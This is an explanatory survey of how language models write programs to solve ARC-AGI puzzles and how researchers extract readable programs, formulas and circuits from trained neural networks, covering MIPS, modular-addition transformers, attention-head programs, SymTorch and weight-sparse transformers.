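In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt described on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, how he had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and chose among them by testing them on the examples. He scored 50% on the public test puzzles. Jeremy Berman added a form of evolution, in which the model repeatedly revises the best programs. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the competition, his system scored 53.6% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 2024, compared with 14% for the model alone.

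ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The new puzzles have the same format but take more steps, and at least two untrained people solved each one. Berman switched from Python to English that year because, as he explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, the new rules were often too complicated for Python and led to long programs that broke easily. His system has the language model Grok 4 write 30 sets of instructions for each puzzle. Other copies of Grok 4 apply the instructions to the examples, and a program scores the results. If no set is perfect, the model revises the best five and then combines them into five new ones. The system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 a puzzle, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25%.

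English instructions have drawbacks too. A Python program gives the same answer every time, but English instructions need a network to carry them out. Berman found that models sometimes describe an object as symmetrical when it plainly isn't, and fail to recognize the error even after correction. So a person who can read the instructions still can't be sure the network will follow them. Trelis reports in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that the approach also didn't work with models weaker than Grok 4.

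Systems that write Python remained competitive. Eric Pang's system, which also scored in the high 20s on ARC-AGI-2, builds a library of Python programs as it solves puzzles. Context7's *ARC-AGI Program Synthesis System* describes it as inspired by DreamCoder. Pang's code, published under the name ctpang, includes 538 programs that the system wrote for the training puzzles. SOAR, which also writes Python, trains its language model on its own attempts, including the failures. The failures are useful because a program that produces the wrong grids for one puzzle correctly solves a different puzzle, the one with those grids as its answers.

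*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) groups all these methods as refinement loops, which propose a solution, test it on the examples and revise it. The loop can also change a neural network's weights. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, started with a network trained on many artificial puzzles and trained it further on the examples in each new puzzle. It scored 24.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a puzzle. Berman scored higher, but the competition's rules kept computing costs very low. The trained weights take the place of a Python program, but nobody can read them.

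Networks with very few weights also did surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million weights, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, with only 76,000 weights, solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1. It starts from random weights for each puzzle, trains on no other puzzles, and uses gradient descent rather than a program search to look for the shortest description of the grids. So a neural network can learn something from three examples and no earlier data, though CompressARC solved only about half as many puzzles as the best single-method systems in Li and colleagues' study.

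### The scores in 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly after that. The table includes the *harness*, the software that gives a model its task and handles its answers. ARC Prize tests official entries on unpublished puzzles, but some companies report their own results on the public ones, which may have appeared in a model's training data.

| System | Puzzles | Score | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
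| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | unpublished | 31% | ARC Prize's harness; reasons in text |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness (2025) | unpublished | 54% | writes Python, tests it and revises it |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | unpublished | 84.6% | on ARC Prize's leaderboard; reasons at length in text |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | public | 88.1% | reasons in text |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Imbue's harness (2026) | public | 95.1% | evolves Python programs |
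| Confluence Labs (2026) | public | 97.9% | language models write programs |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from Chollet and colleagues, and Poetiq's harness raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. Confluence Labs reports its own score. The other figures come from Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026). So by early 2026 a model could do very well by reasoning in text alone, and a harness that ran explicit programs could add to its score. The best of these systems combined text reasoning with programs. In Imbue's system, the model describes the rule in English before it writes any Python. Imbue also tried Berman's approach of keeping the rules in English, but found no significant improvement and much higher costs.

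High scores on ARC don't necessarily mean that a model learned a rule from three examples. While testing Gemini 3, Chollet and colleagues saw it refer to the numbers in a grid by ARC's colours, such as green for 3, although their instructions didn't mention ARC or colours. They concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data. They don't know how much this exposure helped the model, or whether it was deliberate.

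In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games in which the player has to explore and work out both the goal and the rules. People can solve all of them, but the best score by a leading model at release was 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, along with 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. ARC Prize uses the lower figure to compare models. The scores don't show whether the model kept track of a game's rules in text or wrote them out as code,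 as some game-playing systems do.

### Designers' guesses and learned guidance

BPL could learn from five alphabets because its designers had guessed the right structure. Handwriting consists of strokes that start in particular places, so BPL only had to learn which strokes and places were common. The same structure would not help it recognise animals. For ARC, nobody has found an equally good short list of parts. The winning program in the first ARC competition, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. It solved 39% of the public validation puzzles, but its author had looked at those puzzles when choosing the operations. Li and colleagues argue that any restricted language will leave out some of the rules that puzzles need. They give their system ordinary Python, with an optional library of useful functions.

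Python can express any rule, so the system has far more programs to choose from, and the network that proposes them matters a great deal. In Li and colleagues' study, the program-writing model solved 38% of the public puzzles with 20,000 candidates each. A cheaper version with a few hundred candidates solved 14%, and only 4% of the competition's hidden puzzles. Imbue ran one search procedure, with the same prompts, on three language models:

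| Language model | Score alone | Score with Imbue's search |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% |

The search helped every model, but the strongest model without search beat the others with it. Each search starts from a program that returns the grid unchanged and runs for at most 16 rounds, so almost everything in the final program comes from the language model. Blind search would not find such programs in a reasonable time. The method can therefore solve a puzzle from three examples partly because the language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text and code.

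The finished program is still easier to check than an answer alone. To help choose among programs that fit the examples, Imbue gives a small bonus to code with fewer fixed numbers and colours, and asks a language model whether each program would also work on the test grids. A person can make a similar check for the miniature puzzle above by reading the code to see whether it mentions red.

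## Small networks converted automatically into Python

Language models write the Python programs for ARC puzzles, but people can also get a program from a small network trained only on examples of a single task, if they can work out what the network has learned. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a method that automates this by training a small network, examining its inner workings and writing a Python program that does the same job. Max Tegmark, one of its inventors, had already worked with Wu on turning networks into physical formulas. In the long term, the group hopes for AI that people can prove to be safe.

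### From examples to a program

MIPS uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. At each step, one part of the network computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current item, and another part computes the output from the new state. The user describes the task only through examples, such as pairs of binary numbers with their sums.

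Binary numbers use only the digits 0 and 1, called bits, and their columns stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The network receives one column of both numbers at a time, starting with the ones, just as people do when they add on paper. This is how 7 + 3 works:

| Column | Bit of 7 | Bit of 3 | Carry in | Total | Output bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
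| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From the bottom up, the output bits are 01010, which is 10.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task perfectly, because a small network is easier to analyze. It tries larger and larger networks, training five of each size, until one gets every test example right. Then it checks smaller sizes to find the smallest that also works. For binary addition, the smallest network had a hidden state of two numbers.

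Even a tiny network's weights look random at this point, because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour. A network that keeps a running total could store the total itself, or store double the total and halve it for the output. MIPS uses this freedom to simplify the network by rescaling and recombining the numbers in the hidden state and adjusting the other weights to compensate. Where possible, it separates the numbers so that they don't affect one another. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Without these steps, the program for adding up the last five numbers in a list contained lines like `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`, but with them it kept the last five numbers in five variables and added them.

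Next, MIPS runs the network on many examples and records its hidden states. For binary addition, Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 of these states as points and found that they fell into four tight clusters. The network was therefore a finite state machine, a system with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. There are four states and four possible pairs of input bits, so a 16-row table can list every next state. Researchers have extracted such machines from recurrent networks since the 1990s, but a table of unnamed states explains little, so MIPS then looks for a simpler description.

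Four clusters could stand for the four possible combinations of two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of matching clusters to combinations and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. For addition, one bit was the output and the other was the carry, as in the last two columns of the table.

In tasks with larger whole numbers, the hidden states form a regular grid instead of a few clusters. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, and its recorded values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbouring values are 1.5, 3 and 1.5, and MIPS calculates their greatest common divisor, 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 from each value and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the network has been storing whole numbers with a spacing of 1.5 and an offset of 0.2. MIPS finds this grid even though no example produced a 3, which would have appeared at 4.7. The offset is partly arbitrary, because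 1.7 would fit equally well and give 0, 1, 3 and 4. Real hidden states are also slightly noisy, so MIPS tries many tolerances and chooses the grid that gives the shortest description of the data. For hidden states of two numbers, it does the same calculation with areas instead of gaps.

MIPS can now look for formulas that reproduce the table. For bits, it writes out every combination of inputs that gives a 1, and if only the number of 1s matters, it also writes a formula based on their sum. It then keeps the shortest correct formula. For whole numbers, it tries a weighted sum first and then a brute-force search borrowed from AI Feynman, which covers formulas of up to six symbols. It inserts the results into a standard Python loop. Here is the program for binary addition, slightly shortened and with a name for the carry:

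```
def add_binary(s, t):
    carry = 0
    output = []
    for c, d in zip(s, t):
        output.append(carry ^ c ^ d)
        carry = carry + c + d > 1
    return output
```

The two input bits are `c` and `d`. The symbol `^` gives 1 when exactly one of its two bits is 1, so `carry ^ c ^ d` is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The next carry is 1 when at least two of them are 1. People use this method to add on paper, and the network learned it from examples. MIPS named the carry `b` in its version, so a reader has to work out what `b` stands for.

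Michaud and colleagues then rewrote the program by hand in Dafny, a programming language that can check proofs, and proved that it adds correctly. They describe this as a proof for any binary numbers, but the code they verified handles only ten-bit numbers. A computer could also have checked all of the roughly one million possible pairs. The proof applies only to the program, which is enough for anyone who runs it instead of the network.

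### Which programs MIPS could extract

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, each of which turns one or two lists of numbers into a new list. They gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024. MIPS solved 32 and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, but they were often different tasks:

| | GPT-4 Turbo solved it | GPT-4 Turbo failed |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS solved it | 19 | 13 |
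| MIPS failed | 11 | 19 |

GPT-4 Turbo saw a short example of each task, with lists of ten items, and had three attempts to write a program, whereas the networks trained on at least 10,000 batches of 4,096 examples each but had no human code to learn from. Michaud and colleagues wanted to show that MIPS could find programs that a language model missed, and the 13 tasks in the top right of the table support that for the language models of the time. They weren't trying to show that MIPS was the better programmer.

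The selection of tasks favoured MIPS. Michaud and colleagues chose tasks they thought recurrent networks could learn, and removed any on which training failed to reach 100% accuracy. The score of 32 out of 62 therefore measures how often MIPS can extract a program from a network that already does the task perfectly. It does not cover tasks that networks learn only approximately, which include most of what people use networks for.

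In the journal version, Michaud and colleagues list which part of MIPS was responsible for each task. Counting the successes by type shows how much depended on the kind of rule:

| Rule to find | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of whole numbers, such as the sum of the last three | 18 | 17 |
| Formula for bits | 15 | 10 |
| Any other formula for whole numbers | 27 | 5 |
| None (MIPS was not expected to succeed) | 2 | 0 |

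MIPS could extract addition in binary but not in bases 3 to 7. It could also extract addition modulo 3, which keeps only the remainder after division by 3, but not addition modulo 4 to 8.

Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons for the failures. Sometimes the hidden states nearly formed a grid, but noise put a few wrong numbers in the table. A person could still guess the rule from the table, but MIPS accepts only formulas that fit exactly. Training on a smaller range of numbers might help. In other tasks, such as reporting the most frequent digit so far, the network stored information in numbers that varied continuously without forming clusters. To handle these tasks, MIPS would need variables that can hold fractions.

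The method would need further changes to work on larger networks. The largest hidden state in the 62 tasks had 81 numbers. The method would also have to handle transformers, which have no single hidden state that they update at each step, and it would need a better way to label clusters. Eight clusters can be matched to the combinations of three bits in 40,320 ways, which a computer can easily try, but sixteen clusters can be matched to those of four bits in about 21 trillion ways. Researchers pursuing the same aim in language models have mostly worked on small parts of them.

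### A network that adds on a dial

MIPS looks for whole numbers and bits, but a network can do exact arithmetic without storing either. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113. The inputs are two numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer is the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised those but failed on the rest, and it took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all of them right. Nanda and colleagues then worked out by hand how it did the addition.

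The network in effect places each number on a dial with 113 marks, moving 14 marks for every unit, so 1 is at mark 14, 2 is at mark 28, and 9 has gone once round to mark 13. It stores each position as the cosine and sine of its angle. To add two numbers, it adds their angles using formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then scores every possible answer from 0 to 112 by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the combined angle. The score is 1 if the two coincide and less otherwise.

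One dial barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. For 100 + 50, the correct answer, 37, scores 1 on this dial, but 45 is only one mark away and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five dials, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks, and adds up their scores. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 would score about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. When they removed the five frequencies, which correspond to the five dials, performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, performance improved slightly. In Python, the method looks like this:

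```
from math import cos, sin, pi

def add(a, b):
    score = [0] * 113
    for k in [14, 35, 41, 42, 52]:
        w = 2 * pi * k / 113
        x = cos(w*a)*cos(w*b) - sin(w*a)*sin(w*b)
        y = sin(w*a)*cos(w*b) + cos(w*a)*sin(w*b)
        for c in range(113):
            score[c] += x*cos(w*c) + y*sin(w*c)
    return score.index(max(score))
```

A programmer would write `(a + b) % 113`, which gives the same answer for every pair.

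### Translating a network or replacing it

The long program is a translation of the network. Its lines correspond to calculations inside the network, so we can use it to predict what would happen if, say, one of the dials stopped working. The one-line program doesn't explain how the network works, but anyone can understand it, and someone who only wants remainders should use it instead of the network.

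We can write the one-line program because we already know the task. If we didn't, a translation might be the only way to find out what the network computes, and someone would still have to do the mathematics, as people did here, to recognize that the trigonometry amounts to adding a and b. Lemos and colleagues had an easier job with the planets because their search went straight from the network's outputs to a formula for the force, so they never needed to know how the network calculated it.

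MIPS falls between the two. It builds its program from the network's hidden states but favors the shortest version, so the result can keep some of the network's quirks. One task was to report whether two input bits are both 1, which a programmer would write as `c and d`. The extracted program stores two bits from the previous step and updates one of them using a condition with six clauses. These stored bits never affect the output, so the program always gives the right answer. Another extracted program keeps a running total by starting at 884, subtracting each number, and reporting how far the value has fallen. A person can work out what these programs do, but it takes longer than it should.

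A translation may also apply to only one network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that networks trained differently on modular addition learn different circuits. Small transformers used between three and eight frequencies, while simpler networks used as many as possible, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113. Someone who had translated one of these networks would have to start again with another, but the one-line program could replace them all.

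Whether a translation is readable also depends on the variables we use to describe the network. For multiplication modulo a prime number, earlier researchers found all the frequencies mixed together and concluded that networks used a less interpretable method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that their tool was suited to addition. The trained networks turn multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 equal to 3² and 6 equal to 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7, just as 12 is. An analysis using the exponents found only a few frequencies.

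### Programs from transformers and game-playing agents

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extended automatic extraction to small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier items in a list and combining information from them. The researchers first translate the transformer exactly into RASP, which is possible if its normalization steps, which rescale its internal numbers, can be treated as linear operations. The exact translation is far too long to read, because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. They therefore remove every part that makes little difference to the output, and replace tables of learned numbers with simple operations such as "is equal to" wherever that works.

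The remaining program counts as faithful if it makes the same predictions as the transformer on at least 90% of inputs, a looser standard than MIPS uses. Some of the programs were short and familiar, such as one that finds the most common symbol in a list by comparing how often each symbol occurs. MIPS failed on this kind of task, but RASP can express it because its variables can hold fractions. The researchers could extract short programs only from transformers that also gave correct answers for lists longer than those they had trained on, which suggests that the other transformers had never learned one.

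*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that ignores the inside of the network. The researchers simulated a world in which small creatures eat grass, reproduce and die. A network with 300 weights controls each creature. It takes 11 inputs, such as the amount of grass in each direction and the creature's age, and chooses one of five actions. The networks improve by random mutation and survival, without gradient descent. The researchers ran the simulation 1,024 times and selected 243 creatures that had lived long and foraged well.

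To turn these networks into formulas, they trained a transformer on 450,100 random formulas paired with the actions that each one produces. Given 64 examples of a creature's inputs and actions, the transformer writes a formula that would explain them. It took 0.63 seconds, or 4.08 seconds in a more thorough version, and both were more accurate on average than an evolutionary search that ran for 45 minutes. For one creature, it produced:

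argmax(grass to the left, grass above, grass to the right, age)

The function argmax picks the largest of the four values, which stand for moving left, up, right and down. If the values are 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, the creature moves up towards the grass. Once its age reaches 0.7, it moves down instead. The formula matched the network on 509 of 512 random inputs.

That formula is a replacement for the network, since the transformer never receives the network's weights. It also comes from a preliminary experiment, and random inputs may not resemble the situations a creature encounters. The transformer has 5.4 million weights, 18,000 times as many as the network it describes, but anyone can check the formula without reading them by comparing it with the creature's actions.

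Language models can now read some networks' weights and translate them into code. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, used a network with 20,486 weights that plays a simple version of Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra the weights and the rules of the game and asked each to write an equivalent Python program. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Both finished within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Judging by the programs, the network works out where the ball will land, moves the paddle there and ignores the bricks.

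However, this network had never been trained. Astra had designed a strategy and written it directly into the weights, much as Claude did for the networks of Mehta and colleagues. Only 815 of the weights were nonzero, whereas a network trained on the game in the usual way uses nearly all of its weights, most of which are small. So the experiment shows that language models can recover a program that someone has put into a network, which is much easier than finding one in a network that learned by gradient descent.

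Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three new games and asked Astra to describe them from the weights alone, without any tools. It usually worked out where things were on the board but missed much of how the games worked. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it recognised the nine holes and named the game, but thought the player caught a mole by stepping on it, when the player had to stand still to hit it.

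A short program can be extracted from a network only if one exists. Breakout has one, and when Goworek and colleagues asked models for both Python programs and network weights, the programs scored higher. They also asked Astra to write the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which nobody knows a short set of rules. Its three networks were right 49.6% of the time on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit was right 82.0% of the time, and a network of the same size trained on 60,000 examples was right 96.7% of the time.

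## Language models with parts rewritten as programs or trained to be sparse

Each network in the last section did one small job, so a single program could replace it. A language model does far too many jobs for that, so researchers have instead tried to make parts of one readable. Some have replaced parts with Python programs or formulas. Others have trained small language models with very few connections, so that people can trace how they make a prediction. The replacements have worked best for parts that mattered little, and the sparse models need far more computation than ordinary models of the same ability.

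### Inside a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Its layers then add to the numbers in these lists, one layer after another. Attention heads do this by moving information from one token's list to another's, and feed-forward layers do it by processing each token's list separately. The model uses the last token's final list to score every possible next token.

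Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate attention with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". Take the text "Aunt Sally waved. Aunt", which has five tokens if we count the full stop. An earlier head has already added a record of the preceding token to each token's list. A later head, known as an induction head, computes a query from the last token's list and a key from every token's list, and scores how well they match. Here the query matches any token that came after "Aunt". With invented scores, the calculation goes like this:

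| Token | Token before it | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | none | 0 | 0.02 |
| Sally | Aunt | 4 | 0.93 |
| waved | Sally | 0 | 0.02 |
| . | waved | 0 | 0.02 |
| Aunt | . | 0 | 0.02 |

To get the weights, the head raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. For "Sally" this gives 54.6 out of 58.6, or 0.93. The head then computes a third set of numbers, the value, from each token's list, adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and puts the result into the last token's list. Almost all of the result comes from "Sally", which makes "Sally" the likely next token.

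The head does the same for every token in the text, so the weights form a table with one row per token. This table is the head's attention pattern.

### Attention patterns as Python programs

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to write Python programs that produce attention patterns from the text alone. They covered all 1,664 attention heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. For each head, they recorded its patterns on a collection of simple stories and gave Claude a summary of the strongest weights. Claude wrote a function that takes a sentence and returns a table of weights, then revised it once after seeing its best and worst results. The process cost about $150.

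In one example from GPT-2, nearly every token gave all its weight to itself. Another common type of head gives most of its weight to the first token, whatever the text says, and a program for that can be very short:

```
def first_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    return [[1.0] + [0.0] * (n - 1) for _ in range(n)]
```

The researchers scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern. They compared the program's weight with the real one in each cell of the table, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a program for the induction head puts a weight of 1 on "Sally" and 0 elsewhere. For the last row, the smaller weights add up to 0.93 and the larger ones to 1.07, so the overlap is 87%. The `first_token` program would score about 1% on the same row.

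Each head then received the best-scoring program in the library, even if Claude had written it for a different head. The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The paper also reports scores of up to 99%, which can only apply to the best-matched heads, because many heads scored below 60%. BERT, which reads text in both directions, did worst.

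The programs written for a particular head were much less successful, averaging 46% for GPT-2 and 28% for TinyLlama. For over 95% of the heads in both models, a program written for some other head fitted better. So Claude seldom worked out what the head it was given was doing, and much of the success came from having a large library of programs to choose from.

### What happened when programs replaced the heads

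Good overlap doesn't guarantee that the model still works, so Hayes and colleagues put the programs' patterns into the running models, starting with the best-matched heads. They measured the effect with perplexity, where a value of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on the simple stories rose by as little as 16%. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced, so a replacement has to resemble the real pattern.

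The researchers also gave the models six multiple-choice tests of science and everyday reasoning. Scores didn't fall significantly until they had replaced more than 30–40% of the heads. But simply deleting the same heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Heads that give all their weight to the first token often contribute almost nothing, and these are also the easiest to describe with a program. Each test had only 200 questions, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and a modest loss could go unnoticed.

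A program that perfectly reproduces a head's attention pattern is still far from a copy of the head. In the Aunt Sally example, a program could find the token that followed the last "Aunt", but it wouldn't show what the head copies from that token. That depends on the weights that compute the values, which Hayes and colleagues left in place, along with the feed-forward layers. In GPT-2, the weights that determine the attention patterns make up about a sixth of the weights in the layers, so replacing the patterns of a quarter of the heads removes only about 4% of the layers' weights.

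Some of the programs also rely on neural networks. Claude could use spaCy, a language-processing library, to find a word's grammatical role, and spaCy's parser is a trained network. A person can read a line of code that attends to the verb, but the code relies on the library to find the verb.

### Formulas for feed-forward layers

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents a tool that replaces components of a network with formulas. The tool records a component's inputs and outputs while the network runs, then uses PySR, the formula-search program from the planetary experiments, to find a formula for each output. The user can then put the formulas in the component's place and continue training the rest of the network.

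The tool worked well on physics, under the right conditions. Tan and colleagues trained graph networks, the design that Lemos and colleagues used for the planets, on simulations of four particles that attract or repel one another. Such a network passes a message between each pair of particles. Ideally the message is the force, which needs two numbers in two dimensions. The researchers looked for eight formulas in all, two for each of four force laws, and compared networks with different message lengths:

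| Numbers in each message | Formulas with the right form | Average error on the 1/r² force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 of 8 | 24.1 |
| 2 from the start | 8 of 8 | 25.3 |
| 100, cut to 2 during training | 8 of 8 | 23.8 |

Some of the successes had a small extra constant or covered only one of the two directions. The three networks predicted about equally well, but the one with long messages spread the force over many numbers, and the search often failed to find it. Nobody could have identified from prediction error alone which network contained a readable force law.

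A feed-forward layer in a language model is much harder to replace. Tan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 such layers. Each layer takes 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536. A formula search doesn't work with so many variables, so the researchers compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8, and searched for eight formulas. They replaced the layers in order, starting with those whose replacement did the least damage. The model's original perplexity was 10.8.

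| Layers replaced | Perplexity with formulas | Perplexity with the same layers deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| 7 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 30.5 | 51.6 |

The formulas repaired between a fifth and a half of the damage that deleting the layers would have caused. Tan and colleagues attribute most of the remaining loss to the compression, because running the original layers on compressed numbers did about as much harm as the formulas when the researchers replaced only a few layers. In the second layer, however, compression alone raised perplexity by about 5, while the formulas raised it by nearly 2,000.

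The researchers present the method mainly as a way to make models faster, and say that versions with up to seven layers replaced compete well with other small models. But in their measurements, Llama-3.2-1B was faster than the version with five layers replaced and just as accurate.

The formulas also don't make the layers much easier to understand. Their variables are the mixtures of the 1,536 numbers that vary the most, and nobody knows what these mixtures stand for. A person could work through the arithmetic without learning what the layer contributes to a sentence.

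### Training with most weights at zero

A transformer's units are hard to interpret partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this by limiting the connections between units, because a unit with only a few connections can't easily take part in storing many concepts. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually kept fewer, until the sparsest models had only about one in a thousand left.

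To test whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they froze units at their average values, so that those units carried no information about the input, and looked for the smallest part of the network that could still reach an average loss of 0.15 when everything else was frozen. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The remaining part is the task's circuit, and its size is the number of nonzero weights connecting its units. At equal overall accuracy, the circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models. Freezing only a circuit's units badly damaged the model's performance on that task, which suggests that the model depends on them.

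One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For example, the unfinished code `print("hi` is split into the tokens `print`, `("` and `hi`. The first feed-forward layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for any opening quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

| Token | Is it an opening quote? | Which kind? |
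|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 |
| `("` | 1 | 1 |
| `hi` | 0 | 0 |

These values are simplified. A later attention head uses the first number as its key, so the last token gives nearly all its attention weight to `("`. The head uses the second number as its value, so it copies 1 to the last token, and the model closes the string with a double quote. If the string had opened with a single quote, the head would have copied −1. The whole circuit has nine connections. A person can follow these steps and understand what each number stands for.

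Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head marks each opening bracket with a 1 and averages over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets among 8 tokens give an average of 0.25, and one gives 0.125, but two among 32 tokens give only 0.06. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also used their understanding of the circuit to fool the sparse model by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list.

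Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied closely because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day's work. The bracket circuit was less tidy than the quote circuit. Its main units had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and units left out of the simplified description had another 1,217. The researchers think the bracket circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task in advance.

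Sparser training makes a model of a given size easier to read but worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and prediction. However, Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. The researchers conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones.

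They therefore also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one, training the sparse model alongside it with translators between the two at every layer. When they changed the number that represents the kind of quote in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

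### Reading single weights

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single description could cover everything a weight does. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write Python functions describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered mainly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

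To test a description of a weight, they removed the weight and then put it back only in the places the description named. To pass, this had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight, while putting it back everywhere else could undo at most 25%. The description also had to keep working on ten samples of new text. In one of Gao and colleagues' models, 15% of the nonzero weights had a description that passed. The share was 9.6% in another sparse model, trained on simple stories, and 1.5% in an ordinary model of the same design. In Pythia-70m, a standard small language model, it was only 0.4%.

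Sparse training therefore makes single weights much easier to describe, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still failed the test. Even a description that passes covers only when a weight matters, such as after "shouted", and not what the weight does there.

### A more readable copy of a layer

Anthropic's circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues presented in 2025, makes an ordinary model easier to study by training a second network to stand in for its feed-forward layers. The second network has far more units than the original layers, but only a few are active at any time, so each unit is more likely to have a recognisable meaning. The researchers call these units features. In Sawant and Krejčí's example, one feature responds to Michael Jordan and another to sport, and together they activate a feature for a discussion of basketball. Researchers can draw a graph of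 which features influenced which others for a particular prompt.

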